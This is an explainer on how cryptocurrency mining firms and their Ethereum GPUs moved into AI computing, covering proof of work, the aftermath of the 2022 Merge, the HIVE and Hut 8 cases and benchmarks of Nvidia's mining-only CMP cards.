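# How cryptocurrency miners became suppliers of AI computing

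## What do cryptocurrency miners own, and how does mining differ from AI computing?

Cryptocurrency miners run computers that secure a blockchain, a public record of transactions copied across thousands of computers, and receive newly issued coins in return. Since 2019, and on a large scale since 2024, mining firms have turned some of their chips, buildings and power contracts to artificial intelligence (AI). Ethereum and Bitcoin miners made this change separately. Ethereum, the largest blockchain after Bitcoin, stopped using mining in September 2022, so its miners had to find other work for their graphics processing units (GPUs), programmable chips that do many calculations in parallel. Bitcoin miners, whose chips can only mine, later began leasing their sites and grid connections to AI developers. The two groups had different chips because their networks paid for different calculations.

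### Proof of work

No bank or company keeps Bitcoin's ledger, so the network needs a rule for who may add to it and a way to make cheating expensive. Proof of work provides both. Computers compete to find a number by trial and error, and the winner adds the next block of transactions and collects a payment.

A miner starts by gathering waiting transactions into a block and computing a short summary of it, called the block header. *Block Chain*, a reference page in Bitcoin's developer documentation, describes the header as 80 bytes in six fields: a version number, the hash of the previous block's header, a hash that covers all the new transactions, the time, the target, and the nonce, an arbitrary four-byte number included for the miner to change from trial to trial.

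A hash is the output of a function that turns an input of any length into a fixed-length number that nobody can predict or trace back to the input. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) shows that with SHA-256, the function Bitcoin uses, the hash of "ccaf" begins 50896e and the hash of "CCAF" begins 17c791. The miner puts the header through SHA-256 twice. If the result is no larger than the target, the block is valid. Otherwise the miner changes the nonce and tries again.

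The hash is a 256-bit number, so with a target of T, each guess has a probability of about T/2²⁵⁶ of succeeding, and a miner needs about 2²⁵⁶/T guesses on average. The developer guide *Block Chain* uses a target of 2²⁵⁵ as an example, which gives each guess a one-in-two chance, but real targets are far lower. By Cambridge's figures, the whole network was making close to 800 quintillion guesses a second (its hashrate) and needed about 480 sextillion, or 4.8 × 10²³, to find one block. Every 2,016 blocks, the software resets the target so that blocks keep arriving about ten minutes apart. Adding machines therefore changes how coins are divided among miners, but not how many they receive as a group.

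Other computers can check a winning block with a single calculation. The winner receives the fees in the block and a set number of new bitcoins, which began at 50 in 2009 and falls by half every 210,000 blocks, or about every four years, in an event called the halving. The latest halving, in April 2024, cut the number from 6.25 to 3.125 per block, so the world's miners now share about 450 new bitcoins a day instead of 900. The squeeze on profits is one reason they looked to AI.

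Each guess is independent of the one before, so a machine that has failed for an hour is no closer to success than one that has just switched on. A machine that loses power loses only the guesses it would have made while it was off. Miners can therefore switch machines off to reduce their electricity use, and the 49 firms in Cambridge's survey reported that they cut consumption by 888 gigawatt-hours this way in 2023. The machines also send one another almost no data. Each needs a header to work on and reports back when it finds a good nonce.

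### Why Bitcoin went to ASICs and Ethereum kept its GPUs

People first mined bitcoin on ordinary processors. Taylor (2017), in *The Evolution of Bitcoin Hardware*, dates the first GPU mining software to the autumn of 2010 and the first ASIC miner to January 2013. An ASIC is an application-specific integrated circuit, here a chip that computes only one mining algorithm. A good AMD gaming card made 675 million guesses a second on about 200 watts. The Antminer S9, a shoebox-sized machine with 189 ASICs, made 13.5 trillion guesses a second on 1,323 watts. That is 20,000 times as many guesses for less than seven times the power. Once such machines were on the market, mining bitcoin on a GPU no longer covered the cost of the electricity.

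The Ethereum Improvement Proposal *EIP-1057*, which described a new mining algorithm that the network never adopted, explains why ASICs compute SHA-256 more efficiently than GPUs. SHA-256 is a fixed sequence of additions, logical operations and bit rotations. For each one, a GPU must fetch and decode an instruction, read the data, perform the operation and write the result. Most of the time and energy goes to the steps around the operation rather than the operation itself. An ASIC has the whole sequence built into its circuits, and the proposal estimates that this could make it about 1,000 times as efficient.

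Ethereum's designers wanted people to be able to mine with hardware they could buy in a shop. Their algorithm, Ethash, is still a guessing game with a nonce and a target, but every guess requires a long series of reads from a large table of data. Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.ethash*, the official specification, sets out the steps:

1. Hash the block header together with the nonce, and stretch the result to a 128-byte "mix".
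2. Use the mix to pick a place in the dataset, and read 128 bytes there.
3. Blend those bytes into the mix, and repeat until there have been 64 reads.
4. Compress the final mix, hash it once more and compare the result with the target.

The dataset began at 1 gigabyte and grew by about 8 megabytes every 30,000 blocks, reaching roughly 5 gigabytes by 2022. That is far too much to fit on the processor, so it has to sit in separate memory chips. Xilinx's *Ethash Kernel* points out that the address of each read depends on the result of the last, so the hardware can't fetch the data early. Miners got around the delay by working on many guesses at once, and their speed was then limited by how many bytes per second the memory could deliver.

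Each Ethash guess takes 64 reads of 128 bytes, or 8,192 bytes in total. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (Xing, 2025) lists the CMP 170HX, a card that Nvidia sold only to miners, at 164 million Ethash guesses a second. At that rate, the card reads 1,343 gigabytes a second from memory, about 90% of its maximum of 1,493, so a faster processor would hardly have helped.

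A chip designer can't easily beat this with an ASIC, since the ASIC needs much the same memory as everyone else's hardware. *EIP-1057* puts the possible gain for Ethash at about two times. That is still worth having, and some firms did build Ethash ASICs. The proposal suggests that they may have supplied as much as 40% of the network, but it was arguing that Ethash needed replacing. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* (2022) describes the network in its last days as mostly GPUs.

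Those last days came with the Merge, Ethereum's switch from proof of work to proof of stake on 15 September 2022. Under proof of stake, anyone who wants to help add blocks locks up a deposit of 32 ether, Ethereum's own coin, worth about $50,600 that day. A cheat risks losing this deposit instead of the electricity used for mining, and no mining hardware is needed. Tom's Hardware estimated that Ethereum no longer needed mining power of about 900 trillion guesses a second. Some of it moved to smaller coins within hours, and part of it was later used for AI.

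### What AI asks of the same hardware

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, arranged in matrices. Training involves running text through the model, mostly by multiplying matrices, and measuring the error. The next step is to calculate how each weight should change to reduce the error (the gradient) and update the weights. This process repeats for weeks or months. Thousands of chips divide the work, and they must combine their gradients at every step before starting the next.

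Training differs most from mining in how much the chips depend on one another. *Mycroft* (2025), a paper on tracing faults in training clusters, describes chips that have to pass gigabytes to one another within hundreds of milliseconds. If one chip stalls, every chip that depends on it sits idle. The usual remedy, according to *SCOUT* (2026), is to find the fault, restart the job and reload the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. Any work done since that checkpoint is lost. Such faults are common. *Mycroft* cites Meta's count of 419 interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3, or about one every three hours.

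Failures disrupt AI training more as the number of chips grows. Engineers from Meta and elsewhere report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) that when about 100,000 GPUs all had to work in step, only 44% of the time went to useful training. They raised this to 80% by letting a group of chips with a failure drop out and rejoin while the other groups kept training. By contrast, a mine with 100,000 chips loses a hundred-thousandth of its income when one chip fails.

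Running a finished model, called inference, makes different demands on a chip. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read through the weights in memory for each token. *A3C3* (2026) concludes that memory speed limits inference more than arithmetic does. A small model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes. A card that reads 1,000 gigabytes a second can read those weights about 60 times a second, so a single user gets at most about 60 tokens a second, however fast the processor is.

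On this point inference looks a lot like Ethash, and a GPU bought for Ethereum has some of what inference needs, but it may not have enough memory. Ethash used about 5 gigabytes. *A3C3* puts the largest current models at hundreds of billions to several trillion weights, which take up hundreds of gigabytes or more even at one byte each. Operators have to split such a model across several chips, so the delay on the links between them starts to matter. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) names memory and that delay, ahead of computing power, as the things to improve. Miners had no reason to pay for good links. Taylor describes the standard GPU rig of Bitcoin's early years as five cards hung over a cheap motherboard on extension cables.

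How well a particular mining card runs AI has to be measured. Bitcoin ASICs cannot run AI models, because they cannot be reprogrammed and have no large memory to hold a model.

### What a mining firm owns

Bitcoin miners could move into AI computing because they own other assets besides their chips, which need replacing soonest. Taylor calculated that at the pace of competition up to 2017, a mining machine earned more than half of its lifetime bitcoins in its first three months. The pace has slowed since. In Cambridge's survey, about 11% of the hashrate running in mid-2024 was expected to retire by the end of that year.

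A bitcoin mine can house its chips in a plain building, with machines on shelves and plenty of airflow, because an outage costs so little. According to *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), an ordinary data center also has batteries that carry the load for the first minutes of a power cut, diesel generators for longer cuts, fast fiber connections and guarded access. For AI, Cambridge also lists liquid cooling piped to the chips and fast networks between them. Cambridge says that mining sites can often be adapted "far faster than building new facilities", but also that conversion is infeasible for many miners. These statements may apply to different sites.

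Miners also have a grid connection, which is the approved and built link that lets a site draw a stated amount of electricity, and a contract to buy that electricity. Power makes up more than 80% of the surveyed miners' cash operating costs, at a median price of $45 per megawatt-hour, so these firms looked for places where it was cheap and plentiful. Cambridge estimated Bitcoin's consumption in June 2024 at 138 terawatt-hours a year, an average draw of about 16 gigawatts. By December 2025 it had risen to about 190 terawatt-hours a year, or 22 gigawatts, according to preliminary Cambridge figures in TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*. Pilz and Heim put the world's data centers in 2023, including mining, at about 45 gigawatts, and found that grid capacity was already running short in Ireland, Singapore, Amsterdam and Virginia.

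Those 22 gigawatts are spread across many countries and sites of every size, while AI training needs its power in one place, so the total doesn't measure the space available for AI. Based on Pilz and Heim's figure of 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for a 20-megawatt data center, a cluster of 100,000 needs about 125 megawatts at a single site.

Mining firms also have staff who can run a power-hungry site around the clock and deal with a utility, and 41% of those in the survey could raise money through a stock market listing. Because bitcoin miners sell to nobody in particular, they have less experience working with customers such as AI tenants, who have specifications and deadlines.

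The GPUs used to mine Ethereum became available for other work all at once in 2022. AI developers became interested in bitcoin miners' grid connections only later, and the miners' buildings often needed major changes. In the 2024 survey, AI and similar computing still accounted for only 0.46% of the miners' power capacity.

### Timeline, 2017 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
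| June 2017 | Nvidia releases the P106-100, a GPU for mining only | Xing |
| July 2017 | Bitcoin's hashrate reaches 6 quintillion guesses a second; the reward is 12.5 new bitcoins a block | Taylor |
| February 2021 | Nvidia announces its CMP cards, which have no display output, for Ethereum miners | Xing |
| 2021 | China, once home to as much as 75% of world hashrate, bans mining | Pilz and Heim |
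| 15 September 2022 | The Merge ends mining on Ethereum | Tom's Hardware |
| April 2024 | The halving cuts Bitcoin's reward to 3.125 new bitcoins a block | Cambridge Judge Business School |
| 2024 | The bitcoin miner Core Scientific agrees to provide about 500 megawatts to CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, for a projected $8.7 billion over 12 years | Cambridge Judge Business School |
| December 2025 | Bitcoin's electricity use reaches about 190 terawatt-hours a year | TheEnergyMag |
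| December 2026 | The reward is still 3.125 new bitcoins; at 210,000 blocks per halving, the next cut is due in 2028 | *Block Chain* |

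## What happened to Ethereum's mining GPUs after September 2022?

Most of Ethereum's mining GPUs stopped mining within weeks of the Merge. Their owners sold them, switched them off or, in a few known cases, rented them out for AI and other computing. Nobody kept a register of the cards, so the evidence comes from the public records of the blockchains they mined and the financial accounts of a few listed companies.

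### The size of the fleet

Tom's Hardware estimated the number of GPUs mining Ethereum from the network's hashrate, which was about 900 terahashes (trillion guesses) per second. An Nvidia RTX 3080, a high-end gaming card, makes about 95 million guesses a second, so it would take some 9.5 million of them to match the network. Many miners had older and slower cards, so the outlet put the real number closer to 20 million, which implies an average of 45 million guesses a second per card.

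The hashrate itself is an estimate. Analysts infer it from the difficulty (the average number of guesses a block needs) and the time between blocks, about 13 seconds on Ethereum (McDonald, 2021, *Ethereum Emissions*). *Coin Metrics' State of the Network* (Merritt, Waters and colleagues, 2022) put it at about 850 TH/s before the Merge, down from as much as 1,000 TH/s earlier that year.

The average speed of the cards is harder to estimate. McDonald collected the names that miners had given their machines on Nanopool, a service that pools miners' work and splits the rewards. About 8,000 of the roughly 200,000 names mentioned the hardware, which was a wide mix of old and new cards. In benchmarks McDonald also gathered, the median card drew 109 watts, and typical hardware at the time of the Merge made 0.48 million guesses a second per watt. Multiplying the two gives 52 million guesses a second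 per card, which implies about 17 million cards across the whole network. So 20 million is a reasonable estimate, but it could be off by several million.

The estimate of 20 million cards also counts ASICs as if they were GPUs. If ASICs supplied 40% of the hashrate, the highest estimate in *EIP-1057*, then GPUs supplied 540 TH/s and the number of cards falls to 12 million. McDonald found few traces of ASICs on Nanopool: over 500 machines made by Linzhi, and a single miner with more than 300 made by Innosilicon. That suggests ASICs' share was much lower than 40%, though large farms are less likely to include the hardware type in a machine's name.

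Most of the cards were in purpose-built rigs rather than gamers' computers. On Nanopool, 31% of the machines were about as fast as a single GPU, but together they made only 3% of the guesses. Machines with roughly six cards or more made 74%.

### Mining other coins

A GPU could switch from Ethereum to another proof-of-work coin within minutes, but the other coins paid miners much less in total. According to The Block's *What's left for Ethereum GPU miners after The Merge?* (2022), Ethereum paid miners around $20 million a day, while the other leading coins that GPUs could mine paid just over $1 million between them. At the old rate of pay, those coins could support about 5% of Ethereum's machines. Within hours, more than that had switched, which drove down everyone's earnings. An RTX 3090 that Tom's Hardware tested on the day of the Merge earned about $0.65 a day, down from $2.80, and used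 $0.80 of electricity a day at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

In *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (2023), Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues at ETH Zurich measured how many machines switched to other coins anyway. They started with the 100 largest proof-of-work coins and selected those whose hashrate visibly rose around the Merge. They then added EthereumPoW and Ethereum Fair, two new coins that had split from Ethereum so that mining could continue.

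A guess takes a different amount of work on each coin, so the researchers converted everything into Ethash guesses. They looked up how fast 12 popular GPUs ran each algorithm. On the algorithm used by the coin Ergo, the median card made 1.94 guesses in the time it would take to make one Ethash guess, and the best card made 2.45. Ergo's hashrate rose by 123 TH/s, which equals 64 TH/s of Ethash at the median rate and 50 TH/s at the best card's rate. The researchers used the smaller figure, so their totals are lower bounds.

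By this method, the 20 coins that gained the most hashrate took in at least 358 TH/s at the peak on 15 September, or 41% of the 874 TH/s that Ethereum had a week earlier. Using the median rate gives 48%. Ethereum Classic, which split from Ethereum in 2016 and uses almost the same mining algorithm, received 227 of the 358 TH/s.

The researchers then followed the five coins with the largest gains, block by block, until 1 March 2023. The spike ended within days and a slow decline followed. By March, the coins still had extra hashrate equal to at least 12% of Ethereum's old total. The published version, *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (2025), gives 30% in its abstract because that figure is the share of the peak that remained. Income per Ethash guess, counting new coins and fees at market prices, had fallen by 87.7%. Some miners continued because they expected prices to recover,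 wanted the heat or believed in mining.

The 12% refers to hashrate, some of which came from ASICs. Ethash ASICs can also mine Ethereum Classic, and an executive of the mining platform NiceHash said in CoinDesk's *Ex-Ethereum Miners Token Hop to Stay Alive After the Merge* that these machines increasingly dominated mining of that coin. In March 2023 the five coins had 116 TH/s more than before the Merge. If ASICs had made up only a tenth of Ethereum's hashrate and all of them had moved to these coins, they would account for 87 of those 116 TH/s. The share of GPUs still mining could therefore have been well below 12%.

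Other counts from the first two months mostly fall between the two ETH Zurich figures:

| Time | Source | Share of Ethereum's hashrate still mining | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2022 | Kiffer and colleagues | At least 41% | Gains on 20 coins at their peak |
| Just after the Merge | Merritt and colleagues | About 25% | Ethereum Classic only |
| One month after | RxBrad, a pseudonymous analyst, on DSHR's Blog | 23% | All coins in the analyst's count |
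| Over a month after | Ethan Vera of the mining services firm Luxor, in CoinDesk | Under 20%, or 200 TH/s | Other mining in general |
| 1 March 2023 | Kiffer and colleagues | At least 12% | Gains on five coins |

The figures differ mainly because miners kept leaving. RxBrad's count had been 25% a week earlier, and the drop was equivalent to 232,000 RTX 3070 cards shutting down in seven days. No coin covered its electricity cost at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and even at 5 cents, only 14% of the remaining mining was on coins that did.

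Some of the estimates differ because of how they were calculated. Vera's 200 TH/s is 23% of Ethereum's hashrate just before the Merge, which matches RxBrad's figure. It is under 20% only when measured against the higher peak from earlier in 2022. Merritt and colleagues appear to have divided all of Ethereum Classic's 200 TH/s by Ethereum's 850 TH/s, but Ethereum Classic already had about 50 TH/s before the Merge, so its gain would be about 18% of Ethereum's hashrate.

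Before the Merge, Vera told The Block that other coins had room for only about 100 TH/s. That forecast proved close after five months.

### Sold or switched off

By mid-October, about three-quarters of the hashrate had left mining. Blockchain records can't show where the cards went, because a card that has stopped mining computes no hashes, whether it is in a gamer's computer or in a box.

Many miners had sold early. Resale prices in the ETH Zurich study fell in the months before the Merge, as did the eBay prices in Gregable's *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* (2022), apart from a small rise at the very end. Mark D'Aria, head of the used-GPU reseller Bitpro, told The Block that prices had been dropping by 5% to 10% a week and would probably keep falling "for quite a while". At that rate, a card loses 40% to 65% of its value in ten weeks. D'Aria thought that most of the miners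 who had planned to sell had already done so, and that the rest were waiting to see what happened.

Some of those who waited left their rigs off. One hobby miner told The Block that they would pause their rigs rather than sell them if Ethereum Classic wasn't profitable to mine, since everyone else would face the same problem. None of these sources gives figures for how many cards were sold or sat idle.

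The value of the miners' GPUs is also uncertain. Just before the Merge, Vera estimated it at about $7.9 billion and D'Aria at $10 billion to $20 billion.

### Bitcoin machines in the freed space

The rigs had also taken up rack space and electricity, which bitcoin miners could use immediately. McDonald's method divides the hashrate by the efficiency of the cards and adds allowances for power supplies, cooling and losses on the grid. For 874 TH/s, it gives a power draw of about 2.4 gigawatts. The estimated draw peaked in May 2022 at 3.3 gigawatts, with a range of 2.3 to 4.6.

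In October 2022 the computer engineer David Rosenthal estimated on DSHR's Blog how much of the freed power had gone to Bitcoin. The calculation takes Bitcoin's power use before the Merge as 100:

1. Ether mining used about half as much energy as bitcoin mining, or 50.
2. About 75% of ether mining had stopped, which freed 37.5.
3. Bitcoin's hashrate rose by about 20%, starting some 12 days after the Merge. Rosenthal presumed that miners were plugging old machines back in, and so added 20 to Bitcoin's power use.
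4. The net saving was 17.5, or 35% of what ether mining had used.

On these numbers, bitcoin miners took over slightly more than half of the freed power. The third step is the weakest, because Bitcoin's hashrate was also rising for other reasons. Merritt and colleagues point to machines that publicly listed miners had ordered months earlier and were now receiving. An analyst quoted in Rosenthal's post says that cooler weather also meant fewer shutdowns to save power. The post also gives Vera's estimate that only about 4% of Bitcoin's computing power had come over from ether mining in the previous two weeks. If the share was 4% rather than 20%, bitcoin miners took about a tenth of the freed power, and the net saving rises to 67% of ether mining's power use.

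Even by the lower estimate, some sites were back in use within two weeks, while most of the GPUs were idle. Vera explained that bitcoin machines had stayed unplugged for lack of rack space until the GPUs were removed. Former ether sites with cheap electricity were therefore worth having regardless of what happened to their GPUs.

### The cards that went to AI

Nobody has measured what share of the fleet went to AI. Bloomberg's *AI Needs Specialized Processors. Crypto Miners Say They Have Them* (2023) gives the closest figure, an estimate from Bitpro that between 5% and 15% of mining GPUs could be repurposed for AI and related work. Out of 20 million cards, that would be 1 to 3 million. The estimate counts all cards that were good enough, whether or not anyone converted them. A handful of miners had bought high-end chips at the height of the boom because the cheaper ones were sold out. Some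 owners rented their cards through online marketplaces such as Vast.ai. CoreWeave, a former Ethereum miner, built a large GPU cloud, mostly with chips it bought later.

The best records come from two Canadian companies, HIVE and Hut 8. HIVE had bought $66 million of GPUs from Nvidia in early 2021 and owned about 38,000 at the time of the Merge. Its 6.5 TH/s made up less than 1% of Ethereum's hashrate. Afterwards, it used software that kept switching the cards to whichever coin paid best. In its first full quarter without Ethereum, HIVE's gross margin from mining fell 77%, according to HIVE Digital Technologies' *HIVE Announces Quarterly Revenue of $14.3 Million* (2023), and the company wrote down $61.5 million on mining equipment and deposits, including ASICs.

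The same release described a trial of what HIVE calls high-performance computing, which covers AI and work such as rendering. About 450 GPUs, drawing 80 kilowatts, brought in up to $3,500 a day. Bitcoin machines using the same power would have earned about $175. HIVE called the GPU work 25 times more profitable, but these figures are for revenue and differ by a factor of 20. They also leave out the cost of better networks and buildings.

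HIVE was slow to move its other cards to AI work, even though they could earn much more there. CoinDesk's *Crypto Miner Hive Blockchain Touts Privacy of AI Models* reported in June 2023 that 500 cards had earned $230,000 in a quarter, or about $5 each per day. By December, according to HIVE Digital Technologies' *HIVE Digital Expands Its AI Growth Strategy*, 2,600 cards were doing AI and similar work in data centers with fast networks and backup systems. Another 3,000 or so were doing lighter computing in HIVE's mining facility in Boden, Sweden. The remaining 32,000, about 85% of the fleet, were still mining minor coins 15 months after the Merge. Tom's Hardware's *Miner Pivots 38,000 GPUs From Crypto to AI* had already warned that some of the older cards were of little value for AI.

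Revenue also grew more slowly than HIVE had predicted. T-Net's *HIVE Digital Expands Its AI Growth Strategy* (2023) reported that the company's computing business had annualized revenue of $4 million in December 2023 and that HIVE expected this to reach $30 million by the end of March 2024. That forecast included 96 new Nvidia H100s, chips designed for AI. The actual figure at the end of March was $7.2 million, according to Finance Magnates' *Crypto Miner HIVE Sees 8% Revenue Growth, Expands into AI Computing*.

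Later growth depended heavily on new chips. MT Newswires' *HIVE Digital Technologies Invests $30 Million in New NVIDIA GPU Clusters* (2024) reports HIVE's purchase of 248 more H100s and 508 of their successor, the H200. In the year to March 2026, HIVE Digital Technologies (2026) earned $19.5 million from computing, up from $10 million the year before, and attributed the increase to the H200s and strong demand on its GPU marketplace. Mining brought in $278.3 million in the same year. In May 2026 HIVE began renting out 504 newer B200s at $2.90 an hour each, or about $70 a day, compared with $5 to $8 a day for each of the old cards in 2023.

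HIVE counted about 5,500 GPUs in its cloud in June 2026, but the purchases listed here add up to fewer than 1,400. The other 4,000 or so may well be cards it once used for mining, though the company does not say how much of its revenue comes from them.

Hut 8 had planned from the start to repurpose some of its mining equipment. In 2021 it ordered $30 million of Nvidia's CMP mining cards, with a combined 1.6 TH/s according to TweakTown. Its server supplier said in a statement on TechPowerUp that each server could hold four CMP cards or four A100s, which are Nvidia AI chips, so Hut 8 could keep the servers and replace the cards. Blockworks' *Miners Hive Blockchain Technologies, Hut 8 Prep for Ethereum Merge* reported that in August 2022 Hut 8 also installed 180 Nvidia GPUs in British Columbia that mined ether but were meant to switch to AI or rendering.

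Bloomberg reported that Hut 8 earned $16.9 million from high-performance computing in 2022, 11% of its total revenue. This was more than HIVE earned from such computing in the year to March 2025, but the figure covers clients in many industries and does not show how much came from former mining GPUs. Jaime Leverton, Hut 8's chief executive at the time, talked about converting the company's investment in mining infrastructure "to new cards and workloads".

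Hut 8 began its next GPU business in 2024 with 1,000 new H100s, which it installed in a Chicago data center for an AI cloud provider. It forecast revenue of about $20 million a year (Hut 8, 2024). As of June 2025, the company's hardware page, *Compute*, listed no other GPUs.

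## Which mining chips can run AI, and how well?

HIVE was still using about 85% of its GPUs to mine minor coins 15 months after the Merge, even though AI work paid far more per card. This may be partly because many of the cards were bad at AI work. For AI, a card needs to multiply matrices quickly, hold a large model in memory, read that memory fast and exchange data with other chips. Mining Ethereum required only about 5 gigabytes of fast memory.

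Gaming cards, which made up most of the fleet, can run small models. Nvidia's mining-only cards were nearly useless for AI as sold, but in 2026 hobbyists got one of them, the CMP 170HX, to run models with hundreds of billions of weights. Bitcoin ASICs can't run AI models.

### Gaming cards

Nvidia released the RTX 3080, a gaming card popular with miners, and the A100, a data center chip, in 2020 as part of the same generation of designs. Nvidia's specifications show how they differ. One TFLOPS is a trillion arithmetic operations per second on numbers with a fractional part.

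| | RTX 3080 | A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic | 29.8 TFLOPS | 19.5 TFLOPS |
| 16-bit matrix multiplication | 59.5 TFLOPS | 312 TFLOPS |
| Memory size | 10 GB | 40 or 80 GB |
| Memory speed | 760 GB/s | 1,555 GB/s or more |
| Link to the host computer, each way | 32 GB/s | 32 GB/s |
| Direct link to other GPUs, each way | None | 300 GB/s |

Running AI models consists mostly of multiplying matrices, and the A100 does this about five times as fast as the RTX 3080, although the gaming card is faster at ordinary arithmetic. Both chips multiply matrices with special circuits called tensor cores, which process a small block of numbers at once. Many miners had older cards that were less suited to AI than the RTX 3080, and Nvidia's gaming cards from before 2018 have no tensor cores.

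A card's memory size determines which models it can run. Developers often shrink a trained model by storing each weight in fewer bits (quantization), which makes it somewhat less accurate. At four bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 4 GB, one with 32 billion takes 16 GB, and one with 70 billion takes 35 GB (Popular AI, 2026, *NVIDIA CMP 170HX*). The prompt and intermediate results need extra room. An RTX 3080 can therefore hold the 8-billion-weight model comfortably. Its memory speed would allow up to 190 tokens a second for a single user, much faster than anyone reads.

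### What slow links cost

A graphics card connects to its computer through PCI Express (PCIe), a link with parallel lanes. A gaming PC usually gives the card 16 lanes. Miners commonly used a cheap extension cable that gave each card one lane, because a mining card receives only a block header and returns only a nonce. One lane of the PCIe 3.0 standard carries about 1 GB/s.

A slow link does little harm when each card works alone. In rendering, a card loads a scene once and may then spend minutes drawing a frame. A small language model of 4 GB takes about four seconds to load, and after that only text crosses the link. A rig with six cards can run six copies of the model, each serving different users.

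Training a large model is another matter. Take a model with 20 billion weights, or parameters, which is the size of GPT-NeoX-20B, a model that the research group EleutherAI trained on a cluster of A100s. At two bytes per parameter:

- **Weights:** 20 billion × 2 bytes = 40 GB. Four 10 GB cards hold exactly that much, with no room to work in, so just running the model takes at least five.
- **Gradients:** There is one gradient per weight, so each update produces another 40 GB.
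- **Time over a mining rig's link:** 40 GB ÷ 1 GB/s = 40 seconds.
- **Time over a data center link:** 40 GB ÷ 25 GB/s = 1.6 seconds. This is the speed of a 200-gigabit network connection.

If the chips calculate for 10 seconds between data exchanges, they spend 86% of their time on useful work with the fast link and 20% with the slow link.

The example leaves out most of the memory that training needs. The usual method also keeps a more precise copy of each weight and two running averages, which brings the total to about 16 bytes per parameter. That is 320 GB, or 32 of the 10 GB cards, not counting intermediate results. The example also assumes each gradient is sent once, but the standard way of adding up gradients across machines sends each about twice, which would double both times. However, chips can save some time by sending some gradients while they are still calculating others.

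The biggest simplification is assuming a single link. If 32 cards share the model, each has only 1.25 GB of gradients to send, which takes 1.25 seconds even on a single lane. But the data also has to travel between rigs. A rig with eight of those cards holds 10 GB of gradients, and sending them through an ordinary gigabit network port, at 0.125 GB/s, would take 80 seconds even if the extension cables were replaced.

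Operators can make up for slow links by having the cards process more text between exchanges. This works better with a few cards than with thousands, because beyond a certain amount of text per update, adding more barely improves the update. A larger cluster therefore has to divide roughly the same text among more cards. Each card finishes its calculations sooner, but the exchange takes as long as before.

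### Why Nvidia made cards only for mining

Miners were buying up gaming cards in early 2021, so Nvidia tried to separate them from gamers by selling GeForce cards with a limiter that detected Ethash and cut the hashrate, at first by about half. According to Tom's Hardware's *Utility Supposedly Restores Full Mining Performance on Nvidia GPUs*, tools that recovered some of the lost speed soon appeared. One that promised to recover all of it infected users' computers. The limiter targeted Ethereum mining, so buyers had no reason to expect it to slow AI work.

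Nvidia made the CMP series for miners. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's CMP170HX in the Wild With 164 MHps of Ethereum Mining Performance* describes it as a way to ease some of the strain on the supply of GeForce cards. In the announcement Xing quotes, Nvidia said that CMP cards did not meet GeForce specifications, so selling them to miners would not leave fewer cards for gamers.

The series also gave Nvidia a use for imperfect chips. The CMP 170HX contains the same GA100 chip as the A100, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* reports that Nvidia used chips that had fallen short of the A100's requirements. The card sold for about $4,000 to $5,000 in 2021. Nvidia restricted it enough that nobody could use it as a cheap A100. TechPowerUp reported at the time that Nvidia had deliberately cut the link to four lanes of the oldest PCIe standard, about 1 GB/s,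 to keep the card from doing anything but mining. Tom's Hardware's *Crypto Mining Version of RTX 2080 Ti Crippled By PCIe Lanes* reports that the CMP 50HX, a cut-down relative of the RTX 2080 Ti, also lost PCIe lanes and ran games poorly even after users got them to work.

Nvidia reported about $550 million of CMP revenue in its 2022 fiscal year. Xing estimates from this figure and typical card prices that Nvidia sold 460,000 to 640,000 CMP cards that year, including 12,000 to 37,000 CMP 170HXs. The ranges come from three guesses about how the revenue was split among models, and they leave out sales in other years. Even so, CMP cards probably made up only a few percent of a fleet of up to 20 million GPUs, and the CMP 170HX a fraction of 1%.

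### The 2025 test of the CMP 170HX

Xing, an independent researcher, tested one CMP 170HX with 8 GB of memory. It reached about 0.39 TFLOPS in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, close to the speed of an Nvidia card from 2007. The chip's theoretical maximum is 12.6 TFLOPS.

The cause was a restriction on one instruction, the fused multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third in a single step. Matrix multiplication consists almost entirely of such steps, so software uses the instruction heavily. Nvidia had made it very slow on this card but had not restricted separate multiplication and addition. niconiconi's *All GB/s without FLOPS*, an earlier review of the card, gave a workaround, which is to tell the compiler (the program that turns source code into instructions for the chip) not to use fused multiply-adds. With that change, Xing measured about 6.2 TFLOPS, which is 16 times as fast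 as before but half the theoretical speed, as expected when each step takes two instructions instead of one.

At 16-bit precision, two benchmark programs came close to the theoretical 50 TFLOPS, but PyTorch, which researchers use to build many AI models, reached only 6.3. Xing found no practical fix, so a buyer who wanted the higher speed would have had to write custom software.

Memory speed was intact at close to 1,500 GB/s, so the card should have been good at generating text. Xing ran Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, small enough to fit in six number formats. Xing estimated the card's expected speed by scaling an A100's results by memory speed (1,493 ÷ 1,555, or 96%). The card generated text at 39% to 78% of that estimate. The compiler change raised the low end to 50% for the more heavily compressed versions.

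The card did worse at reading a prompt, which a model does before it starts to answer. The model processes all the prompt's tokens together, so it reads the weights far fewer times and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Xing estimated the card's performance at this step by scaling the A100's results by the number of active processing units (70 against 108). Even after the compiler change, the card reached only 14% to 45% of that estimate. Xing suspects that the software could not use the tensor cores.

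These results come from one researcher, one card and a very small model, but they fit the restrictions others had found, and the pattern makes sense for a card with fast memory and slow arithmetic. The 8 GB memory limit mattered more in practice, because it ruled out most useful models regardless of the card's speed.

### Larger models on unlocked cards

By July 2026 some owners had got past that limit by unlocking memory that Nvidia had disabled. A free program called CMP Unlocker increases the usable memory from 8 GB to 64 GB on one version of the card, and from 10 GB to 40 GB on another. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Prices Surge Past $1,000* warns that results vary from card to card, because Nvidia may have disabled some of the memory because it was faulty.

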